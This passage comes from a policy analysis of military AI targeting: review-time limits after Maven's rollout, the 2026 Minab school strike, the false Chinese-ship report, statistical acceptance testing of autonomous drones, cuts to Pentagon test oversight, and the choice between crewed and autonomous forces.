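The Patriot crews had about a minute because missiles are fast. Staff who plan air strikes usually have longer, but software can also leave them less time for each target by giving them more targets to check. According to the official Steckler cites, Maven raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000 and later 5,000.

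The official did not say how many people checked the results. If each target had one reviewer, 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts would have 14,400 minutes a day to divide among the targets.

| Targets a day | Minutes for each target | Reviewers needed to keep 144 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 1,000 |

These figures are capacities, and actual strikes were fewer. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran in 2026, or about 340 a day. The same 20 reviewers would have had about 42 minutes per target at that rate. But the pace was uneven, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

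Staff had chosen many of those targets long before, so some of the checking could have happened in peacetime. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, called the time available for review "exceedingly small" and expected mistakes to follow. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control.

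### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Most of the dead were children. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, while Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, but US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were responsible.

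Satellite images, which anyone can compare, are strong evidence that the target data was out of date. The building had once belonged to a naval base, but a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) showed that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015. The New York Times (2026) found that its watchtowers were gone, its walls were blue and pink, and a sports field had appeared. According to people briefed on the preliminary findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

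An analyst had noticed the change, but investigators found that the analyst's note was missed and that computer systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. A Chinese summary of US reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), dates the note to 2019. CNN's sources go further, saying that staff, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

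AI's role is much less clear. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. The base was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list for years, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

By September, officials were telling US reporters that overreliance on AI had contributed to the Minab strike. 凤凰网 reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, and that Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired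 US general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision.

These accounts may be compatible. People could have put the wrong label in the database, Maven could have passed it on as a recommendation, and staff could have shown automation bias by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. This reconstruction is plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody has published how long anyone looked at this target or what the screen showed.

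US forces made comparable mistakes before Maven was widely used. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with US strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed them up if it merely copies existing procedures.

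There is also little evidence that the software has made targeting more careful. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when US forces began using early versions of Maven there, with no sign that the software had reduced it. The rise could have other causes, such as a change in the fighting.

Since Minab, Palantir has changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation (Keating, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026). Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026). An automatic check for old images could well have caught this error. But it could also make staff more confident that anything without a warning is safe to strike, so somebody should measure how often the new check misses a stale record.

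### The report about a Chinese ship

CNN reported on September 18 that US intelligence had received a false report in the spring that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's article, in which four sources describe plans to intercept the vessel. Keating adds that an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One source thought it had "almost started a war".

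All of this rests on unnamed sources. CNN's report doesn't explain how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. The software may have invented the claim or accurately summarised a bad document, and these failures need different remedies. Outsiders don't know whether the analyst tried to check the answer, so the evidence doesn't support Keating's description of the incident as a textbook case of automation bias.

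Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, is more cautious in her interpretation. She says bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources, but AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the information came from. The planes took off because of a conclusion, and a reader further up the chain may have had no way to see how weak its basis was.

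### Making human checks work

The simplest remedy is a minimum review time. If reviewers had to spend at least 15 minutes on each target, the 20 reviewers in the example could approve no more than 960 a day, however many the software produced. But extra time helps only if reviewers have something to check the target against. Human reviewers would normally have looked over the Minab target in the day or two before the strike, according to Albergotti, but without comparing old and new images they would have had little reason to doubt it. The evidence is better for limiting how long people watch a screen. Bainbridge's half-hour figure suggests that the company should rotate its reviewers at least that often.

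*Independent information* addresses the weakness shared by the Minab and Tornado cases. If two reviewers each miss half of all errors, and their misses are independent, only a quarter of the errors get through. But the second reviewer may catch none of the errors the first missed if both rely on the same outdated database. The company's reviewer should have a scout's report or a second drone's view, and should also see the date of any stored image displayed next to the target.

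He should also record his own answer before he sees the machine's label. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in "To Trust or to Think" (2021), with 199 people doing a nutrition task. Making people think first, or wait for the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance more than showing them explanations did. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, so a tired crew may try to bypass them.

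Some direct evidence supports *training on known failures*. In "Misuse of Automated Decision Aids" (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced the adviser's rare failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The study was small, and the training did not eliminate over-reliance on the adviser. For the company, such training would mean showing each new reviewer the turretless tanks, striped lorries and plywood decoys that have fooled its detector.

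*Practice without the machine* should slow the loss of skill, but it has to cover the right skills. In "The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit" (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The company's pilots should therefore practise finding their place on the road and identifying vehicles without the software's boxes, as well as flying the last 500 metres by hand.

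Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, combines several of these ideas by proposing that people act as *handlers* of AI systems, much as soldiers handle military dogs. A handler cannot explain exactly why his dog does what it does, but he knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that this familiarity matters more than technical transparency. Handlers would start working with the system while it was still in training, see which mistakes it made and try to trick it. In the field they would decide when to use it and when to stop it, and they would be responsible for the result. Afterwards they would help the technicians repair it.

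The comparison with dogs has limits, some of which Wood points out. One mistake can spread through a whole network of machines, which does not happen with dogs. Soldiers may also grow too attached to their machines. Wood mentions one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, even though the robot was meant to spare soldiers such risks. Wood suggests that handlers get to know the software and treat the drones that carry it as expendable.

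Retraining adds another difficulty, because an updated detector may behave like a different dog. If the company installs a new version every two weeks, its handlers will have little time to develop instincts about each one, and instincts from earlier versions could mislead them. Wood presents his approach as a sketch and reports no trial of it. Trying to break the system is the easiest part to adopt, and it resembles the failure training that Bahner and colleagues found useful.

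With any of these remedies, the commander still needs to know whether her reviewers are catching errors, and she can find out by planting some. Airport security software does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The company could insert old images with known wrong labels into the reviewers' queue, provided the software removes each one before anybody can launch a drone in response. The results would give her the catch rate she needs to judge whether a reviewer improves on the machine. She would need more than twenty planted errors for a precise estimate, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent.

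## Testing a system before it is accepted

The company may already have acted on some of the detector's mistakes by the time planted errors show that a reviewer misses half of them. The commander therefore needs evidence before she accepts the drones, and one impressive demonstration won't be enough. Testers usually gather this evidence in seven stages.

### From a claim to a system in use

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
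|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Which results would count as failures | Whether the claim is true |
| Sample the operating conditions | Which conditions the evidence will cover | Performance in conditions that nobody listed |
| Simulate | Design faults, and differences between software versions, over thousands of runs | Failures caused by anything missing from the simulator |
| Run live trials | How often the real system fails in the sampled conditions | Rare failures, unless there are hundreds of trials |
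| Have a team try to make it fail | That a weakness exists, and how much effort it takes to exploit | That there are no other weaknesses |
| Test with ordinary operators | How well crew and machine work together | How they will work together after months of use |
| Monitor in use | Performance against the real enemy | Errors that nobody sees or records |

An acceptance test needs a precise claim. "The drone can track vehicles" is too vague, but testers could check whether, once a pilot has locked on to a moving vehicle from 300 to 500 metres away, the drone strikes something else in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts in each of six listed conditions. They should agree on the wording before the first flight, or someone may later dismiss an unwelcome result as outside the intended conditions. They should separately count attempts in which the drone breaks off, because it has then missed its target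 without striking anything else.

The six conditions might be clear daylight, dusk, snow, smoke, heavy civilian traffic and jamming. The last five can occur together, which gives 32 combinations if each is either present or absent. Nobody can test all of those thoroughly, so the testers should choose the ones that are most likely or that the enemy can most easily create. Omitting an important one can leave a system unprepared for combat. Steckler reports that the Pentagon's Replicator programme fielded Switchblade attack drones fairly quickly, but that they underperformed in Ukraine because limited initial testing had left them unprepared for the electronic warfare there.

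A simulator can run 100,000 attacks overnight, including ones that would be too dangerous to fly. However, if it draws snow as a white road under a clear sky, its results don't show how the drone performs with snowflakes on the lens. Testers can check the simulator by running some of the same conditions in the field. If the drone fails in 2 of 100 simulated attacks in snow but in 12 of 100 real ones, they should not use the simulator to estimate its failure rate in snow. They can still use it to find faults and decide which live trials to fly. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) requires live data to validate digital models and keep them up to date.

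The team that tries to make the system fail should include people who had no part in building it. The team's attempts are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. A more useful result is how much effort a successful attack took, such as two days and $50 worth of paint.

US law requires field tests to establish whether a weapon suits "typical military users". For the company, that means testing with its own crews on a night shift, without the manufacturer's engineers beside them, because engineers know which situations to avoid and may avoid them without noticing.

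Monitoring begins when the company accepts the drones. The commander should decide in advance what would make her stop using them. If the true rate of wrong strikes were 1 percent, the chance of two or more in the first 20 attacks would be less than 2 percent. Two or more would therefore be strong evidence against a claimed rate of 1 percent, though she may well want to stop after the first.

### How many clean trials are enough

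Suppose the drone fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate, meaning that a system with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 percent of such test series.

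| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Ten perfect demonstrations support only the claim that the drone fails less than 26 percent of the time. In the maker's summer tests, the tracker lost its target in 5 of 100 flights, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent.

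These limits apply only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. If 15 of 300 clean trials took place in snow, the testers can say that the failure rate is below 1 percent for that mixture, but only that it is below 18 percent in snow. To support "below 1 percent" for each of the six conditions, they need about 300 clean trials per condition, or 1,800 in total. The trials must also be reasonably independent. Three hundred passes over the same lorry on one afternoon share the same light, background and pilot, so they provide much less evidence than 300 varied trials.

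A good system can fail such a strict test. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the rate the claim allows, would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22 percent of the time. Even at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one failure in the 1,800 trials is about 83 percent. The testers should therefore plan for a few failures and decide beforehand how many extra trials each one will require. If the developers fix the fault instead, the earlier clean trials will have tested a different version from the one the company will fly.

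Every software update raises the question of which earlier test results still apply. An update to the map display probably does not affect the evidence about tracking if the two are separate parts of the software. A retrained tracker can behave differently in any condition, so strictly speaking its count of clean trials restarts at zero. At an illustrative 40 trials a day, 1,800 trials take 45 days, but the company hopes to install a new version every two weeks. That schedule allows four days for retesting, which is enough for 160 trials, or about 27 in each condition. If all are clean, they support the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 11 percent in each condition.

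The old evidence still has some value, because testers can run both versions on the same recorded flights and examine every case in which they differ. If the new tracker keeps its target in 40 recordings where the old one lost it, and loses it in 3 where the old one kept it, the update is probably an improvement. Testers can also use those 3 recordings to decide where to concentrate their live trials. But they cannot learn from recordings how a drone would have flown after a different decision, because the camera followed the old drone's path.

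### Testing the crew and the machine together

A machine and its operator can each pass a test and still fail as a pair. For example, a guidance module that hands back control correctly in smoke and a pilot who flies well by hand would both pass separate tests. Only a joint test would show that the pilot takes over too late to hit the target.

CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a component or a whole system may not match its performance in operations. The company should therefore record at least five results for crew and machine together:

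- *Detection*: the share of real targets that the pair correctly identifies, including those for which the software raised no alert.
- *False alarms*: the share of harmless objects that the pair would have attacked, and separately the share that the software flagged.
- *Time*: how long the pair takes from the first image to a decision, and how often it misses the 45-second window. An average can hide the slow cases, in which the vehicle escapes.
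- *Wrong overrides*: how often the reviewer changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Testers need the number of correct answers too, since 9 wrong overrides out of 90 are much worse than 9 out of 900.
- *Recovery after failure*: how long the crew takes to notice a fault that the testers introduce without warning, and how often it regains control in time.

The testers should give the same kinds of case to people alone, the machine alone and the two together. Without all three results, they can't tell whether the reviewer adds anything. Each person should see different images in each arrangement, because they may otherwise remember the answers. The order should vary too, so that tiredness does not always affect the same arrangement.

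Wrong answers from a good detector are rare, so this test also needs many cases. If a reviewer catches around 60 percent of the machine's errors, testers need about 90 errors to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. A detector that is wrong 10 percent of the time would produce that many in about 900 images. Planting extra errors saves time, but if half of the answers are wrong, reviewers will soon become more suspicious than they would be on the road, so a long session with few errors is more realistic.

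Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, want independent testers to evaluate US targeting software. The testers would compare its accuracy with that of human analysts on classified operational data, measure how carefully operators check its output at the pace of a real campaign, and repeat tests for invented answers and hostile inputs whenever a model changes. This would fill an important gap, because the latest public comparison between Maven and human analysts dates from 2024.

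### What testing costs

Testing a guidance module that may sell for $300 would cost $900,000 if each of the 1,800 trials destroyed a $500 drone. No company would pay that for its own drones, but the cost spread over an order of 10,000 modules is $90 each, and it would be lower if most drones broke off before impact. It therefore makes sense for a national buyer to test how often the module fails, and for each company to test how well its own crews use it.

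Testing has always been a large part of developing a weapon. Steckler cites a report by the research organisation RAND that puts it at 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. These figures are averages for conventional programmes, so they are a poor guide to the cost of testing software that changes every few weeks.

Steckler's history of the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, shows that fielding a system can take years even when the contract is awarded quickly. After an urgent request in 2011, the Navy awarded Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the helicopter flew a year later. The Navy could not use it in operations until 2019, after six more years of development and assessment. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

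The Navy spent six years preparing the Fire Scout, longer than it used the aircraft, which supporters of faster fielding could cite. But development and testing overlapped, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to testing. The accidents after the aircraft's approval are also a reason to doubt that shorter tests would have produced a better one.

The missile defence system THAAD is a clearer warning against haste. The Pentagon signed the contract in 1992 and testing began in 1995, but the system failed its tests for years. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first THAAD system entered service only in 2008, and some tests after software upgrades failed as recently as 2020. Early haste seems to have slowed the programme overall, and years of earlier testing did not guarantee that the upgraded software would work.

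### The case for fielding sooner

Delay can also do harm. Suppose the company flies 20 drones a week, and terminal guidance would raise the share that reach their targets from 15 to 75 percent, in line with the CSIS estimates. Over six weeks of extra testing, 18 drones would reach their targets instead of 90. If the company skipped the extra testing and then found the module useless in snow, it could go back to flying by hand and would have lost little.

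Ukraine has largely followed this reasoning. According to Steckler, testing and approving an uncrewed system used to take one to two years and now takes as little as two weeks. A soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Combat also exposes systems to conditions that a test range cannot provide, including a real enemy, real jamming and tired crews.

As Steckler points out, this works best for cheap drones with a person choosing the targets. It works less well for a machine that identifies targets, because its worst errors are irreversible and may go unnoticed. A crew can see that a drone has crashed but may never learn that a lorry it destroyed was carrying civilians. If nobody checked most of the results, ten thousand combat flights provide less evidence than they seem to.

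The commander can combine the two approaches by testing each function more or less heavily depending on the harm its failure would do. She might accept a navigation update after 59 clean trials, since the worst likely result is a lost drone. A faulty change to the tracker could cause a strike on the wrong vehicle, so she should keep the old version until she has much more evidence that the new one works.

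US policy also calls for both speed and assurance. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump blamed "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slow adoption of AI. He ordered national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available "without delay". The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.

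The memorandum gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods, with the secretary acting through the head of the National Security Agency. It also called for a plan that should include an AI test range if money is available. Kane and Chaudhry consider these the right priorities but object that no office is responsible for assurance as a whole and that the work has no dedicated funding. The published memorandum sets no one-month deadline for agencies to deploy new models, although Kane and Chaudhry write that it does. The 30-day rule they describe elsewhere in the article comes from the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026.

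### Who is left to do the testing

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. He said this would remove redundant functions, help the armed forces get weapons sooner and save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

Sources differ on how many posts the office had before the cut. Breaking Defense reports that it had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and was left with 30. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists posts by department. These add up to only 89 in May 2025, then 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The office has therefore recovered some posts but has at most about half as many as before.

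The number of programmes it oversees has also fallen, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were between two and three programmes per civilian post before the cut, nearly six just after it and, if the list had not changed again, about four in January. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them.

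Newer weapons may be the most likely to escape oversight. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route were on the oversight list in February 2026. Oversight staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise, and that they worried the armed services might use the fast track to avoid certain tests. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

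GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight and increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office but also know its work best. GAO does not identify a weapon that failed in service because of the cuts.

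Outsiders will find it harder to check in future. In August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to produce the analysis behind his estimate of the savings. They also pointed out that the 2026 defence act requires the office to have a large enough budget to do its job.

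The Pentagon's AI offices are also understaffed or hard to assess from outside. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026. That office was then part of the Chief Digital and AI Office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found in November that the renamed office's website listed only two leaders and that Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running Maven.

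The Department of Defense has published ample guidance on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire tests. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development, and the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the department's general test policies also require early involvement of testers, regular feedback from users and more use of digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to a real system. The department fully accepted 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations.

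Guidance is of little use without people and facilities to apply it. In the 2026 defence act, Congress authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. In the meantime, the Pentagon relies heavily on tests that vendors run on their own products.

Kane and Chaudhry nevertheless agree with Hegseth that many of the old barriers had to be removed. They distinguish between checking whether software is secure enough for a military network, which can take 12 to 18 months, and checking whether it does its job. They would grant provisional security approval much sooner and monitor the software continuously, but would not relax performance testing. Because a secure detector can still mistake a bus for a tank, this seems a better way to save time than cutting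 all reviews equally.

### Certification before the contract

A buyer has the most influence over a manufacturer before signing the contract. ARI, a US advocacy group that works on AI policy, proposes that Congress require military AI systems to pass a certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing:

- the training data and its known gaps
- the conditions in which testers have validated the system
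- the conditions in which its performance should get worse
- the failures found in testing
- the uses for which it has no certification

Such a card would have shown the company's commander that the maker had tested its tracker only over dry farmland in summer. It would also have given her superiors a reason to refuse a January mission in snow, or to pay for more trials first.

The proposal has drawbacks. A small firm may not be able to afford hundreds of trials without a contract, so the government might have to fund them or provide the test range. A certificate also becomes out of date when the software changes. Each card should therefore name the exact software version tested, and the contract should state which updates require new trials and who pays for them. Someone independent also has to check the card, because the manufacturer may otherwise use it mainly to advertise the system.

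## Choosing the mix of forces, staff and purchases

Even if a drone's model card is accurate, the enemy may have changed by the time the drone arrives. The most expensive US weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). An enemy who changed his methods every 8 weeks would do so 78 times in 12 years. Factories can build small drones much faster, but armed forces still need years to set up the crews, training ranges and contracts behind them. The drone company's buyers therefore have to choose before they know how good autonomy will become or how well the enemy will counter it.

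### Wait, rush or mix

The buyer could keep crewed systems until autonomous ones are proven, move quickly to large numbers of autonomous systems, or buy a mix of the two that can be changed later.

One argument for waiting is that crewed systems already work, and a force that gives them up cannot quickly get them back. A retired tank officer writing in Small Wars Journal argues that cheap mass cannot replace "high-end, combined-arms maneuver", in which tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft support each other. He would keep attack helicopters because they are versatile and can fly from rough ground. Early buyers may also get unfinished systems. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined a US fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and that programmes were leaving the route without anything troops could use.

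Nobody can say when autonomy will count as proven, and a force that waits until then gets no practice with it. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, warns that American soldiers might then have to catch up under enemy fire. Steckler doubts that the United States could change to autonomous systems after a major war began. Chinese components would need replacements that do not yet exist before mass production could start, and the forces would need new doctrine, training and supply chains.

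Supporters of buying autonomous systems in large numbers point to the price of the alternatives. An opinion article in Breaking Defense proposes moving $10 billion from the CH-53K, a Marine Corps transport helicopter that costs over $100 million, into drones and other cheap uncrewed systems. That sum would buy fewer than 100 helicopters or, at $100,000 each, 100,000 attack drones. The comparison makes the drones look like better value than they are, because no attack drone can carry troops and heavy cargo. If a large stock of drones is delivered at once, all of it can also become obsolete at the same time, especially if every drone has the same detector.

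The case for combining drones with other forces draws on the history of the tank. Modern War Institute's *The Future of Drones in the US Army* compares how France and Germany adopted tanks between 1918 and 1940, and concludes that drones should join the combined-arms team instead of being treated as a "silver bullet" or a novelty added to the existing force. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, warns against both treating drones as an independent arm and using them only to help other arms do what they already do. It argues that the US Army made both mistakes with the aeroplane and the tank.

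The Modern War Institute article nevertheless recommends a separate drone branch. Such a branch need not conflict with War Room's warning if it trains and promotes specialists while its units fight under commanders of mixed formations. Ukraine created a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, and its ordinary brigades kept their own drone units.

A mix also requires the force to maintain two sets of training programmes, spare parts and tactics, and the force gets little in return if nobody can change the proportions later.

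### What jamming does to the choice

Suppose that piloted drones hit their targets 80 percent of the time without jamming and 15 percent with it. Autonomous drones of equal cost hit 50 percent of the time either way, because they need no link once a person has given them a target. All these figures are illustrative. If the enemy jams a share $j$ of sorties, the piloted drones' average hit rate is

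$$0.80(1-j)+0.15j=0.80-0.65j$$

This falls to 50 percent when $j=0.30/0.65$, so autonomous drones are better once the enemy jams more than about 46 percent of sorties.

| Fleet | No jamming | Half of sorties jammed | All sorties jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | 80% | 47.5% | 15% |
| Autonomous | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Even mix | 65% | 48.8% | 32.5% |

The even mix of piloted and autonomous drones is never the best fleet in the table, but it limits the loss if the buyer misjudges how much jamming to expect. Under constant jamming, piloted drones have a hit rate 35 percentage points lower than autonomous ones, while without jamming, autonomous drones have a hit rate 30 points lower than piloted ones. The even mix is at most 17.5 points below the best fleet.

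If jamming were the only danger, a cautious buyer would do better with autonomous drones alone, since their hit rate never falls below 50 percent. A mix becomes a hedge when the autonomous drones have a weakness of their own. For example, painted stripes might cut their hit rate to 10 percent while pilots still hit 80 percent. An enemy who could afford either paint or jammers, but not both, could hold an autonomous fleet to 10 percent and a piloted fleet to 15 percent, but an even mix would still hit at least 32.5 percent. A fleet with about 38 percent piloted drones would do slightly better, hitting 37 percent in the worst case. This protection disappears if both types fail for the same reason, as they would against a plywood tank good enough to fool both pilots and software.

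The company can gain more by choosing which drones to fly each day. Suppose it has 20 piloted and 20 autonomous drones, and flies 20 on a clear day and 20 on a jammed one. If it flies ten of each type both days, it can expect 19.5 hits. If it flies the piloted drones on the clear day and the autonomous ones on the jammed day, it can expect 26, compared with 20 from an all-autonomous fleet and 19 from an all-piloted one. The commander must be able to detect the jamming before launch and have crews for both types. If both days are jammed, she runs out of autonomous drones after the first and gains nothing over flying ten of each type both days.

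The result also depends on the assumption that both types of drone cost the same. If a plain drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $300, then $40,000 buys 80 piloted drones or 50 autonomous ones. The autonomous drones then score more hits for the money only when the enemy jams more than 75 percent of sorties. But the threshold stays at 46 percent if the company is short of crews instead of money, because each crew can fly a limited number of sorties.

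A buyer also benefits from being able to change the order. Suppose jamming affects 20 percent of sorties for six months and 70 percent for the next six. Over the year, piloted drones would hit 51 percent of the time and autonomous ones 50 percent. A buyer who started with piloted drones and could switch to autonomous ones within two months of the increase in jamming would average 56 percent. If switching took six months, it would come too late to help that year. Smaller, more frequent orders can therefore be worth paying extra for.

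### What Replicator delivered

The Replicator programme was the Pentagon's main attempt to field autonomous systems in large numbers. In 2023 the Biden administration promised several thousand expendable systems, for use in more than one type of warfare, within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 the programme had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

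Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. The programme had no budget line of its own because its leaders hoped to move faster by using the armed services' existing money, but the services then insisted on their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office managed the Switchblade's aircraft and another managed its munition. The officials have an interest in blaming the process, but their claims about the split offices and borrowed budget are easy to check.

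The Pentagon has since put one executive in charge of each group of related weapons and abolished its slow joint process for setting requirements. Steckler points out that the old process at least defined what the military needed, and that manufacturers may now be unsure what to build. The Pentagon also lost about 8 percent of its civilian staff in 2025, leaving fewer people to do the extra work.

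### Why the Army kept the Shadow

The Army was slow to change its mix of Apache helicopters and Shadow drones. The Shadow was a stopgap for a retiring scout helicopter. In Steckler's account, the Army chose it because it was familiar, available and cheaper than the armed Gray Eagle drone. The Shadow needed a substantial runway, although the Apache squadrons trained to fly from rough sites. Units investigated Shadow crashes almost as thoroughly as if a helicopter and its crew had been at risk, which discouraged them from experimenting.

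The Army spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the pairing before ending it in 2025. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end. Steckler's squadron was named the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, largely for its persistence with the drones.

This history suggests that a buyer should decide in advance which results would lead it to cancel an order. For example, the Army could have agreed to review the programme as soon as any unit chose to deploy without its drones, as some did. Such a rule would not have depended on junior officers telling their superiors that the programme was failing.

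### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

The US Air Force is investing in a more expensive mix with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it chose both General Atomics and Anduril to build them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* gives the total as at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for the programme and another $150 million for advance purchases.

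Both types have now fired an air-to-air missile, Anduril's Fury in July and General Atomics' Vengeance in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The targets were digital, so the tests showed that the aircraft could launch a missile but not that they could shoot down a real opponent. Australia's comparable aircraft, the Ghost Bat, destroyed a flying target drone with a missile in December 2025. Both American types are due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, but the Air Force says it will release only limited details.

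The armed services are still buying crewed fighters. In September the Navy picked Boeing, which already makes the Air Force's new F-47, to build its next carrier-based fighter, the F/A-XX (Losey, 2026, *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy’s F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter*). William Toti, the nominee for Navy undersecretary, expects the Navy to fly uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) before the F/A-XX (Williams, 2026, *Navy will likely fly CCAs sooner than F/A-XX, White House nom says*). If he is right, Navy pilots will start working with CCAs while still flying older fighters, and the Navy could use that experience when deciding how many F/A-XXs to buy.

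### Common standards

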